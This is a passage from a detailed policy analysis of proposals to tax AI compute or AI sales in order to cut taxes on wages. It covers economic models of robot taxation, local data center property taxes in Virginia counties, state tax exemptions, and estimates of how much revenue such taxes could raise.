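The main exception economists have found concerns the condition about labor. Governments tax people by income, so a machinist and a designer who both earn $60,000 owe the same. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models the effects of this limit. In the model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers but sees only incomes. If it is too generous, a non-routine worker can work a few hours, earn what a routine worker earns in a full week, and collect the same help. A robot tax narrows the gap between their wages, so the non-routine worker would have to work more hours to match a routine worker's income and is less tempted to do so. The government can then give routine workers more help.

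The best robot tax in their model is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the one after that, and then zero. It ends because the people it helps, who chose routine work before automation and can't change occupation, have retired by then. This schedule would be hard to stick to, because each later government would be tempted to keep taxing robots. Rebelo and colleagues also reject Gates's original reason for a robot tax, replacing lost revenue, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

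*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) gives a formula for the best robot tax that doesn't require modeling what robots do. The tax depends mainly on how much robots change wages at each level of income, which other economists had already estimated. One study found that wages fell about 0.4 percent as American workplaces added robots between 1990 and 2007. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT news article, gives the resulting tax as 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. An earlier draft of the paper put it at 3.78 to 6.42 percent, so the exact figures are unreliable. Iván Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." The best tax may also fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows, because each additional robot then changes wages less.

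Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) is even less favorable to Arnold's proposal. In his model, the government should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. But it can get most of the benefit by adjusting the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. This gives weak support to Arnold's plan to cut taxes on labor and no support to taxing computing power instead.

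A tax of 1 to 3.7 percent on a $40,000 chip comes to between $400 and $1,480. The 3 percent taxes that Amodei and Casar want are about this size, though they would fall on sales. Khosla's 20 percent rate is far higher.

These estimates may not carry over to AI. Factory robots competed with people who earned less than the engineers who benefited from the robots, whereas AI competes with office workers, many of whom earn more than manual workers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* that the government should subsidize AI as long as it is only narrowing the gap between office and manual pay, but tax it once office pay has fallen so far that office workers start to consider manual jobs. They think that point could come soon, but they don't give a tax rate.

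These taxes are all designed to change wages rather than raise money, but Arnold's would have to raise enough to pay for a tax cut that voters notice. The robot research supports a low tax on machines in some circumstances, but a low tax might not raise enough to pay for that cut.

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe a more distant exception. If autonomous AI systems one day produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources, taxes on human consumption may no longer raise enough revenue. The government would then have to decide how much to take from the AI systems each year and how much to leave for their growth.

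### Whether compute deserves a subsidy

Albrecht also considers whether the right tax on compute might be below zero. The standard rule is to tax a harmful activity by the harm each additional unit does to other people. The same rule implies a subsidy for activities that help them.

He gives two ways compute might do so. Chipmakers learn by making chips, and what they learn makes later chips cheaper for everyone. Compute may also be a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, whose makers can't charge for all the inventions it makes possible.

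Albrecht then doubts his own argument. The chipmaker Nvidia may keep most of the gains from its own learning, which would weaken the case for a subsidy. He doesn't think economists know how to design the subsidy, and he distrusts such arguments in general, because anyone can assert that AI has wonderful or terrible side effects. His heading, "The optimal rate is below zero," is therefore stronger than his conclusion, which is only that the case for a corrective tax isn't obvious. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists side effects that favor a tax, including higher power bills near data centers and lost income for artists. Nobody has totaled the good and bad side effects, so they don't settle whether to tax compute or subsidize it.

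### Deciding what counts as compute

Even if legislators rejected these arguments, they would have to define what they were taxing. Albrecht asks whether the tax would apply when a graphics chip renders a video game or a phone corrects someone's spelling. If the law covers only specialized AI chips, companies will relabel or redesign them. If it covers every processor, it will also tax laptops and ordinary cloud software. He expects requests to exempt medical research, climate modeling and national security, and lobbyists would fight over each exemption.

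Faivre and Cen mostly agree with the case against a tax on computing power, and their agreement carries some weight because they support carefully targeted AI taxes. If the law taxes models above a certain size, developers will keep their models just under it. If it taxes purchases of data center time, the largest companies will build their own data centers. "Developer" is also hard to define, since thousands of firms adapt models that somebody else trained.

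The amount of computing a model uses is a poor measure of how much human work it replaces. Computing is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single step of arithmetic. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a company improves its model so that it writes the same website with half as many FLOPs, the company's tax falls by half, even though the model replaces just as much human work.

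Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens, but a token isn't a standard unit either. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. When they reason, many models also produce tokens that outsiders can't see. The group proposes that cloud companies check the counts from outside. Where that fails, the tax would use an average rate for each type of model, and auditors would get access to the model as a last resort. The group concedes that only the audits would work today.

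A percentage tax on AI sales avoids most of this. If a company sells $1 worth of tokens and the rate is 10 percent, it owes 10 cents however it counts the tokens, and its accounts already record the sale. But someone still has to decide which sales are AI sales. An office software package at $20 a month may include an AI assistant that has no separate price. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing whatever companies market as AI, which would at least discourage them from exaggerating their products' use of it. The tax would also miss companies that run open-weight models themselves, because no sale takes place.

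A tax on AI sales also answers the production efficiency objection only if it exempts sales to businesses. Irwin and colleagues would exempt them. Albrecht rightly replies that what remains is an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services, which nobody should call a compute tax. Under the exemption, a family would pay the tax on its chatbot subscription, while a company that replaced its call center with AI would pay nothing. Without it, the company would pay too, but the problem of the $80 task would return.

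### McCluskey: a tax for emergencies

Peter McCluskey, who had earlier proposed a tax on AI chips, answered Albrecht in July on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He accepts that the tax would be inefficient, but objects that Albrecht only asks which taxes are best in normal times. McCluskey wants to know what a government should do if AI suddenly destroys so many jobs that tax revenue collapses just as millions of people need help. He fears a debt crisis, and then political chaos as desperate voters look for other ways to seize wealth.

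McCluskey treats the compute tax as a last resort. He would first levy a 30 percent value-added tax, a 2 percent tax on land values and a 35 percent corporate tax, each about as high as he thinks is safe, but he calculates that this would still leave a gap of a trillion dollars. He wants the compute tax to be temporary, and he thinks companies could do little to escape it at first because data centers take years to move.

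Economic theory gives him some support here. Companies can't undo their past chip purchases, so an unexpected tax on existing chips changes their behavior little as long as they believe it won't happen again, which is a lot to assume. The tax would also be hard to keep unexpected if Congress drafted the bill in advance, as McCluskey recommends.

McCluskey identifies a gap in Albrecht's argument, because the theorem is little help to a government that has used up its better taxes. But this doesn't support Arnold's proposal, because McCluskey would save the compute tax for an emergency in which wages had collapsed and every other tax was near its limit. Arnold would use it in ordinary times to pay for a tax cut, which would leave less in reserve for such an emergency.

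### An efficiency argument against a political aim

Arnold proposed the swap to limit a backlash. The efficiency argument doesn't address whether it would, because production efficiency concerns how much the economy can make from its resources. A politician could accept every step of the proof and still think that public acceptance of AI was worth a slightly smaller economy.

Arnold's best reply comes from Albrecht, who describes a ban on data centers as an extreme tax on compute. If angry voters would otherwise get such bans, and a 3 percent tax would stop them, then the tax is the more efficient choice by Albrecht's own standard. This argument works only if the swap calms voters, and none of the three replies tests that.

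Because of the efficiency argument, Arnold still has to explain why a less wasteful tax couldn't pay for the same cut. The critics' preferred replacement is a broad tax on consumption, which would undo much of what he wants. A worker who gained $600 from a lower payroll tax would pay a good part of it back at the store, and nobody would credit AI for the rest. A tax on consumers' AI subscriptions would preserve production efficiency and at least be clearly linked to AI, but it would fall on the same voters Arnold hopes to win over, and they would see it on every bill.

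## Using data center property taxes to lower residents' taxes

Judge Glock, director of research at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, replied to Arnold that local property taxes on data centers can reduce other taxes and improve public services. Ginn covers the reply in one sentence and presents it as an addition to Arnold's point.

Glock made the same case at length in *The Surprising Heart of the Data Center Boom*, an article on Loudoun County, Virginia, for the institute's magazine, City Journal. In *Are Data Centers Good for Communities?*, an interview with Susan Pendergrass, he said the main benefit of a local data center is "the fiscal bump local communities can get." He would let each county decide whether the money is worth the noise and the effect on the view, and he expects poorer places to accept data centers more often.

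By late summer the industry's defenders were using the argument too. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker had included property tax revenue in a six-part case for data centers, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped spread. Washington Examiner's *Data centers generate billions. So why is your tax bill going up?* offered a diagnosis similar to Arnold's at the county level, blaming part of the backlash on local governments that collect windfalls while residents struggle to tell what they got.

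### How a county taxes a data center

Two property taxes usually apply to a data center. The real property tax covers the land and the building, as it does for a house. The personal property tax covers the equipment inside. Loudoun's 2026 rates are $0.805 per $100 of value for real property and $4.15 for data center equipment, so servers are taxed at about five times the rate of a house. LegiScan's *VA HB828* (2018) shows that Virginia law lists computer equipment in a data center as its own class of property.

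According to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*, companies report by March 1 the equipment they had in the county on January 1 and what it cost, including shipping and installation. The county then taxes a percentage of that cost, set by the year of purchase, instead of appraising each server.

Henrico County, near Richmond, uses a steep schedule. According to Henrico EDA, the county's economic development authority, its rate is $2.60 per $100. On a $40,000 chip the tax works out like this:

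| Year of tax | Share of cost taxed | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | $520 |
| Second | 30% | $312 |
| Third | 20% | $208 |
| Fourth | 10% | $104 |

The tax over the four years totals $1,144, or 2.9 percent of the purchase price. This is within the range that Costinot and Werning's formula gave for a tax on robots.

Such a tax is nearly a local compute tax on equipment. It avoids much of the difficulty of defining which computers to tax, because the county taxes those in data centers and can ignore phones and gaming laptops. But it targets AI imprecisely. The county taxes a server that stores old email as much as an AI chip of the same price and age, and it charges no more for a new chip that does twice the work for the same price.

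Albrecht's objection to taxing business inputs also applies to Loudoun's property tax on data centers, which creates some tension in Glock's argument. He defends Virginia's sales tax exemption for servers by arguing that a sales tax should fall on final consumption, yet he praises Loudoun for taxing the same servers every year. He can't easily call the county's tax a fee for services, since by his own account Loudoun spends only about 4 cents of each dollar on serving the data centers. A better defense is that data centers pay the tax in exchange for the community's consent. Glock speaks of "fiscal horse-trading," and a county that got nothing for hosting a data center would have little reason to allow one.

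### Loudoun County, Virginia

Loudoun is a wealthy suburb of Washington with about 440,000 residents and 200 data centers. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, it expected $417 million in taxes on data center buildings and $879 million on the equipment in them, for a total of nearly $1.3 billion. According to Glock, that is 45 percent of the county's tax revenue and more than Loudoun spends on everything outside its schools. (Other reports give shares from 38 percent to almost half, probably because they divide by different totals or use different years.)

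Loudoun County's tax rate on homes has fallen from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in 2008 to $0.805 now. Buddy Rizer, the county's chief of economic development, credits the growth of its commercial tax base. In the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia into a data center hub*, he says the 48-cent cut saves the average homeowner about $3,800 a year, which implies a home worth roughly $790,000.

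Rizer's figure probably overstates how much data centers lowered the tax rate. When home values rise, a county can lower its rate and still collect the same amount from each house, so some of the 48-cent cut might have happened without data centers. In a statement that Bader reproduces in *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, Loudoun says the rate would likely be more than $1 without data centers.

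| Rate per $100 | Yearly tax on a $790,000 home |
|---|---|
| $1.285 (2008) | $10,152 |
| $1.00 (the county's minimum estimate without data centers) | $7,900 |
| $0.805 (2026) | $6,360 |

By the county's estimate, data centers save this homeowner at least $1,540 a year. Congress would have to cut the payroll tax by about 2.6 percentage points to save a worker with a $60,000 salary as much.

Homeowners may still not notice the saving, because it is relative to the higher bill they would get without data centers. Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate* reports that the average bill would rise by about $141 in 2026, even though the rate stayed the same, because homes had gained value. The county's cuts to its vehicle tax are easier to see. It cut that rate by 67 cents in fiscal 2026, saving the owner of a $30,000 car $201 a year, and named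 data center revenue as a major reason. Renters who own cars also get this saving, but they benefit from the lower rate on homes only if landlords pass it on.

Next door, Prince William County has made the exchange more openly. In April 2026 its supervisors cut the real estate tax rate from $0.906 to $0.865, which took $56 off the average residential bill, according to Prince William County's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*. They also raised the rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50. In Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, the supervisor who proposed the increase described it as "shifting more of the tax burden off of residents and onto data centers." The county made this swap by adjusting existing taxes, which fits Arnold's 2025 remark that turning a dial is easier than starting something new. Unlike his proposal, it lowers property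 taxes rather than taxes on work.

### The sales taxes that states give up

Counties tax servers every year, but most states let companies buy them free of sales tax. The Tax Foundation considers the exemption correct in principle, though it notes that states often attach conditions about economic development. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott 2026) cites a count by the advocacy group Good Jobs First, which found that 36 states had subsidies specifically for data centers and only 11 of those disclosed which companies received them.

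Texas gave up a reported $1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Scott. Ginn cites Texas Tribune reporting on projected losses of about $1.6 billion by 2027 and nearly $1.8 billion a year by 2030. The $1.6 billion comes to about $50 for each of the state's roughly 31 million residents. In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott called for phasing out the state's incentives, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott*. Seven months earlier he had joined Google to announce a $40 billion investment in the state.

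Virginia created its exemption in 2010, after it lost a project to North Carolina. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* puts the cost at roughly $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. According to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026), opponents say the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes raise. The state's loss is larger than Loudoun's gain, but other counties tax data centers too, and Virginia would not collect the full $1.6 billion if ending the exemption led companies to buy their servers in another state.

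The exemption also redistributes money within Virginia. Its cost falls on the state budget, and therefore on all Virginians, while the property taxes go to the few counties that host data centers. Families in the southwest, for example, help cover the cost but get none of Loudoun County's property tax revenue.

The Virginia Senate voted in 2026 to end the exemption early. After a long budget stalemate, a special session in late June produced a compromise, which TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* calls essentially what industry lobbyists had asked for. The exemption stays until 2035. In return, data centers will pay a surtax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years, including on power they generate themselves. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power uses about 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so it would owe about $9.6 million a year.

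The surtax can't raise more than $600 million a year, about a third of the revenue lost to the exemption. But it is probably the closest any state has come to taxing the use of compute, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. Virginia now exempts server purchases and taxes the electricity servers use, while its counties tax the servers' value.

### Georgia's plan to cut income taxes

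Georgia came closest to Arnold's swap. In 2018 its legislature exempted data center equipment from state sales tax, and Matt Brass, a Republican state senator, voted for the exemption. In 2026 he led the effort to end it for new projects, and he and other lawmakers proposed using the money to cut residents' income taxes. Their proposal would tax computing equipment to reduce a tax that falls mostly on wages.

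Brass lives near the proposed site of Project Sail, a $17 billion data center campus on more than 800 acres southwest of Atlanta. Local opposition to the project "probably flipped me 100% on the issue," he said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026).

The exemption cost Georgia $10 million in 2020, and a state audit projected that it would cost $625 million in the next fiscal year. The audit found that about 70 percent of data center construction in the state would have happened without the exemption.

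The Senate passed the income tax cut in February and SB 410, which would repeal the exemption, in March. House lawmakers wanted to use the new revenue to fund a property tax cap instead. The Senate's approach resembled Arnold's plan, while the House's was closer to Glock's. Kenny Mullins, a construction union leader, objected that the state had promised the exemption until 2032 and that his members would lose work.

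The two chambers had until April 2 to agree, and Governor Brian Kemp, who had vetoed a repeal in 2024, could veto this one too. Brass was negotiating with Kemp's office. Bloomberg Government reported this on March 30, before the final votes.

Georgia has roughly five million workers, so the plan's $625 million would be worth about $125 a year to each. If the projects that depended on the exemption went elsewhere and revenue fell in proportion, the figure would be under $90. It would be even lower in the first years because the repeal covered only new projects.

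Project Sail's developer, Prologis, says the data center campus would bring Coweta County $100 million a year in taxes. That is more than $600 for each of the county's roughly 150,000 people. Residents still came to a commissioners' meeting in "Stop Project Sail" shirts.

### Aging equipment and competing counties

Revenue from a tax on fast-aging equipment depends on companies continuing to buy more of it. Suppose the data centers in a county buy $1 billion of equipment every year and scrap it after four years. On Henrico's schedule and rate, they owe $28.6 million a year. If they stop buying, they owe $15.6 million the next year, $7.8 million the year after, and $2.6 million the year after that. The buildings would still owe tax, but the equipment tax, which is the larger part of the revenue, would be gone by the fourth year.

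Loudoun is in no immediate danger of this. Glock points out that data centers keep replacing old chips with more expensive ones, which raises revenue without any new buildings, and companies may still finish tens of millions of square feet already in the pipeline. But the county ended automatic approval for new data centers in March 2025. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) attributes 69 percent of the growth in the county's taxes to data centers, so a slowdown in construction would affect the budget well before any data center closed.

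Since 2023 the county has put tens of millions of dollars a year into a stabilization fund. Loudoun Coalition wants it to go further and use "excess" data center taxes in place of new debt, with no property tax subsidies for homeowners. This is prudent, but residents won't see the money in their tax bills, so it is a poor way to win them over. Using the money to cut residents' tax rates is also risky. Participants in a discussion on the newsletter Progress and Poverty noted that if data centers left, the county would have to restore the old rate. Residents would see a huge increase, even though they would only be paying what they would have paid without data centers.

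Some residents would accept that trade. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher in Loudoun, says in Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property taxes to stop the data centers, which is almost exactly the minimum saving on the $790,000 home.

Local governments also compete for data centers by offering low taxes. Prince William County once taxed computer equipment at $1.25 per $100, while it taxed most other personal property at $3.70. The county's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022) says the low rate probably helped the industry grow there. Abilene, Texas, approved an 86 percent property tax break for a developer in 2025, according to AM 570 The Answer's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*. A break that large leaves a government with 14 cents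 of each dollar it could have collected, so it has little money to lower residents' taxes.

Lynn McKee, who directs the commercial real estate program at Georgia State University, thinks such breaks defeat the purpose of having a data center. "These are not job generators — these are real estate tax generators," he said in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). But counties differ in bargaining power. Loudoun can charge $4.15 because companies want to be near its fiber network and one another. Prince William has more than tripled its old rate. A county without special advantages would find it harder to charge high rates because, as Glock says, a developer turned away by one county can often find another.

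Glock doesn't expect other places to match Loudoun. Asked whether most data centers built today have that kind of fiscal impact, he answered "Absolutely not." But he says a single data center can supply a third or more of a small rural county's budget, so the places that gain most per person may be little-known ones.

### Local tax cuts and a federal swap

A federal compute tax would solve some of these problems. A company couldn't avoid it by moving to the next county, although it could by building abroad. The tax could also pay for a cut in payroll taxes, which would benefit workers who live nowhere near a data center.

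Spreading the money that widely makes each person's share much smaller. Loudoun's $1.3 billion in data center taxes comes to about $2,950 per resident. The same amount divided among everyone in the country would be less than $4 per person. A national tax would collect from every data center, but it would have to raise far more than $1.3 billion to give most people a benefit close to what Loudoun's homeowners get.

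The two approaches also tax the same machines. A one-time federal tax of 3 percent on a $40,000 chip would be $1,200, and a company in Henrico would owe it on top of the $1,144 it pays the county over four years. If companies responded by buying fewer chips or putting them in Canada, counties like Loudoun would lose some of the revenue that keeps residents' taxes down.

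## How much of the tax on wages a compute tax could replace

The federal government collects far more from workers than counties collect from data centers, so a compute tax would have to raise a great deal to replace much of that revenue. In February, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, projected that payroll taxes would raise $1,826 billion and individual income taxes $2,751 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September (*The Budget and Economic Outlook*, 2026). Together, the two taxes made up 82 percent of projected revenue.

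The government actually collected $5.40 trillion, about $200 billion less than CBO had projected, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Lower tariff revenue more than explains the gap. CBO had expected tariffs to bring in $418 billion, but they brought in only about $173 billion after the Supreme Court threw out many of them. CBO's figures for payroll and income taxes are therefore probably still close.

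Some of that $4.6 trillion comes from dividends, capital gains and business income. The taxes employers withhold from pay are a rough measure of the part that falls on wages. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that from October through April, withheld taxes were $2,228 billion of the $2,831 billion in combined income and payroll taxes, or 79 percent. The same share of the full year's total would be about $3.6 trillion. That estimate is probably a little high, because CBO subtracts refunds from the other taxes even though many refunds return money that employers withheld.

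### What a one-point cut costs

A short formula gives the size of the swap:

cut in the labor tax rate = compute tax rate × compute base after firms respond ÷ wage base

The compute base is whatever the compute tax applies to, such as a year's spending on data centers. The wage base is all the wages and salaries employers pay, which CBO expects to equal 42.0 percent of GDP in 2026. CBO's revenue figures imply a GDP of about $32 trillion, so the wage base is about $13.4 trillion.

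The one-point payroll tax cut that would save the $60,000 worker $600 would therefore cost about $134 billion a year. Each billion dollars that a compute tax raises would save that worker about $4.50 a year. The same revenue would save the worker somewhat more if Congress cut only the Social Security part of the payroll tax, which doesn't apply to wages above a yearly cap.

### Three taxes at roughly today's size

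The table applies the formula to a 10 percent tax on AI data center investment, Amodei's 3 percent tax on AI revenue, and Cuban's tax at its ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens. Every row except the second assumes that companies don't respond to the tax.

| Tax | Yearly base | Revenue | Payroll tax cut, in percentage points | Saving on a $60,000 salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of AI data center investment | $448 billion | $44.8 billion | 0.33 | $200 |
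| The same tax, with the base a third smaller | $299 billion | $29.9 billion | 0.22 | $133 |
| 3 percent of AI revenue | Each $100 billion | $3 billion | 0.02 | $13 |
| 50 cents per million tokens | 18 quadrillion tokens | $9 billion | 0.07 | $40 |

The investment figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’* (Gioino, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that investment in AI computing infrastructure reached about 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The table assumes the same pace for a full year.

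That is probably too low by now. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft passed $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. A 10 percent tax on all of that would save the worker earning $60,000 about $325 a year. But the total includes data centers in other countries and things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out smaller builders. A reasonable guess for the current saving is $200 to $325.

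AI revenue is harder to total, partly because a cloud company may bill a customer for AI and ordinary data storage together. The table therefore shows what each $100 billion of AI revenue would yield. If taxable revenue were $500 billion a year, Amodei's tax would save the worker $67.

The token count is the least reliable number in the table. *Taxing the machine*, a post in ranbeer's Substack newsletter, puts the market at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. That covers only models that companies reach through their own software, and token use has probably grown a lot since. Each additional quadrillion tokens a month would raise $6 billion a year and save the worker $27.

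The total is at least close to the $10 billion a year that Cuban's token tax could raise, according to TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. Cuban would use the money to reduce the federal debt, so none of it would go to Arnold's tax cut. He would also exempt open-source models and AI that runs on people's own devices, according to Digital Today.

Korinek told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark that Albrecht quotes, that a compute tax would bring in a little money but "would not really make a significant impact." The table supports this, since even the investment tax would replace only about 2.5 percent of the payroll tax. Replacing all of it from the same base would require a rate of about 400 percent, which would stop almost all chip purchases.

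Albrecht cites Korinek while discussing a universal basic income, which is much harder to fund than a payroll tax cut. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, and $45 billion would cover less than 1 percent of that. A payroll tax cut of $200 a year would still be worth having, though it comes to less than $4 a week.

### How companies would respond

If AI investment fell by a third, the saving would fall from $200 to $133, as the table shows. It is unclear whether a 10 percent tax would reduce investment that much. Albrecht expects companies to move model training to Canada, the Gulf states or other places with cheap electricity and lower taxes. Building new data centers abroad would be easier than moving training out of existing ones, and a tax on investment applies only to new data centers.

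A one-third drop might be a mild response to the token tax. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March, according to the corporate spending platform Ramp. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add 74 percent to the September price. OpenAI's average price was 48 cents, so the tax would more than double it.

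As prices fall each month, a fixed charge also adds a larger percentage to them. When Ramp's average price was $1.15, the same 50 cents would have added 43 percent. Roytburg reports that part of the price drop came from customers switching to cheaper models, which shows that businesses consider token prices.

A tax on revenue can be large compared with profits even when its rate is low. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax* (Michel 2026) applies a 3 percent revenue tax to a model $1 billion data center with annual revenue of $220 million and a pre-tax profit margin of 15 percent. The tax is $6.6 million, a fifth of the $33 million profit. In Santa Clara County, California, federal, state and local taxes already take 80 percent of the model data center's profit, so the new tax would take the rest.

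This example assumes the data center can't raise its prices. If it could charge about 3 percent more without losing customers, its profit would hardly change. Michel's result is a good reason to expect less building in places where taxes are high and profits are thin, but it is a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

A compute tax would also reduce corporate income tax revenue, because a company can normally deduct a business tax from its profits before it calculates its 21 percent corporate income tax. If every payer were profitable enough to use the deduction, a $44.8 billion compute tax would lower corporate tax revenue by about $9.4 billion. The worker's saving would then be $158, even if AI investment didn't fall.

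The Tax Policy Center argues that slowing AI and raising revenue are conflicting aims. If the 10 percent tax reduced AI investment by a tenth, it would raise about $40 billion and leave most of the industry's plans intact. If it cut investment in half, it would slow AI considerably but raise only $22 billion.

### How much AI would have to grow

Saving the worker $600 a year would take $134 billion a year in revenue. For a 10 percent tax to raise that much, AI investment would have to reach $1.34 trillion a year, three times its pace in early 2026. That would be 4.2 percent of today's GDP and 1.5 times what the country spends on defense.

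This is plausible, since AI investment doubled as a share of GDP in the year before Epoch AI's estimate. Michel cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year. A 10 percent tax on that would raise $140 billion and save the worker about $625, if the United States could tax all of it and companies spent just as much despite the tax. The real figure would be lower because some of that spending will surely happen abroad. Michel correctly points out that even a 100 percent tax wouldn't cover the federal deficit, which reached $1.99 trillion, but Arnold doesn't propose to close the deficit.

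Revenue from a compute tax could drop sharply, because investment can fall as quickly as it rose. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four large companies will spend nearly three times as much this year as they did in 2024, and investors are watching for returns. If spending went back to its 2024 level, a tax on it would lose almost two-thirds of its revenue. Congress would then have to raise the payroll tax again, borrow, or find another way to pay for Social Security.

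A tax on AI revenue would probably be steadier, because customers pay for AI services every month whether or not anyone is building data centers. But at 3 percent, it would need $4.5 trillion in taxable sales, about 14 percent of GDP, to fund the $600 cut. Khosla's forecast implies AI revenue of $750 billion to $1 trillion in the 2030s. On that revenue, Amodei's 3 percent rate would save the worker only $100 to $134 at today's wages. Khosla's own 20 percent rate would save $670 to $890 if the money went to cutting the tax on wages.

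To raise $134 billion a year, Cuban's tax would need about 22 quadrillion tokens a month, 15 times the late-2025 count. Token use could plausibly grow that much quickly. At September's price, businesses would pay about $183 billion a year for those tokens before the tax. A token tax could fund a large payroll tax cut sooner than the other taxes mainly because its rate is so high.

So for now, at low rates, the swap would be small. It could become large within a few years if AI investment keeps growing, or if Congress accepts a much higher rate than Amodei's. Wages will grow too, so the possible cut in the wage tax rate will increase only if compute grows faster than wages.

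### Whether wages are a shrinking tax base

Some supporters of AI taxes, including Irwin and colleagues, worry less about today's revenue than about what happens if taxes on wages can no longer fund the government. Governments outside the United States share this worry. Income tax makes up about 46 percent of Canada's tax revenue and 52.4 percent of France's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

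Revenue from taxes on wages has not yet fallen in the United States. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, reports that income and payroll tax collections rose by $169 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that corporate income taxes fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, over the same period. One likely reason is that companies can now deduct the full cost of equipment at once and are buying a lot of it. If so, the AI boom has so far reduced taxes on profits more clearly than taxes on wages.

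Michel agrees with Bunn and Muresiano that labor's share of national income is roughly stable. He puts its long-run average at 69 percent and says it is now close to that. The share rose from the mid-20th century until the early 2000s, fell modestly, and has since recovered.

Michel's measure of labor's share excludes depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages. That makes sense for judging how workers and owners divide the income they can spend. But AI chips lose value quickly, so a boom in chips adds to both GDP and depreciation. Wages could therefore fall as a share of GDP while labor's share on Michel's measure stayed the same. Wages as a share of GDP are probably the better measure of whether wages can keep funding a government that spends 23 percent of GDP.

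That measure shows a slight decline. CBO estimated that wages and salaries were 42.3 percent of GDP in 2025 and projected 42.0 percent for 2026. The difference is about $96 billion in wages and perhaps $13 billion in payroll tax, more than the token tax in the table would raise. Tax data also hint at a decline. Withheld taxes grew by 3 percent from October through April, barely faster than prices, while other income and payroll taxes grew by 11 percent. The withheld share of income and payroll taxes fell from about 80 percent to 79 percent.

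These changes are too small and too recent to show a trend, and rising share prices or changes in tax law could explain the second one. CBO expects the wage share to stay near 42 percent through 2036, but it also assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. If AI adds much more, the wage share may be less stable than CBO expects.

The Reason Foundation accepts that a large fall in demand for workers could cause fiscal problems, but thinks it is too soon to rewrite the tax code because of that possibility. Current data favor that view, but they are of little use for predicting what would happen if AI replaced workers on a large scale. Estimating those effects requires economic models.

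### AI and the federal budget over 30 years

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work through four scenarios in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They don't say how likely each one is. The Congressional Budget Office projects that, without any extra boost from AI, federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP now to 175 percent in 30 years.

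| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Fall in number of workers | Debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 136 percent |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | The top fifth | None | 126 percent |
| Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 points | The top fifth | 2 percent | 126 percent |
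| Permanent job losses | 1 point | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 6 percent | 126 percent |

Debt is lower than CBO projects in all four scenarios, even when AI puts many people out of work permanently. This counts against the idea that AI must leave the government short of money. But most of the improvement comes from lower spending as a share of GDP. In the shared-growth scenario, debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP. Higher revenue as a share of GDP contributes only 2 of those points, while 30 come from programs growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security, for example, raises retirees' benefits in line with prices, so those benefits fall behind wages when productivity grows quickly.

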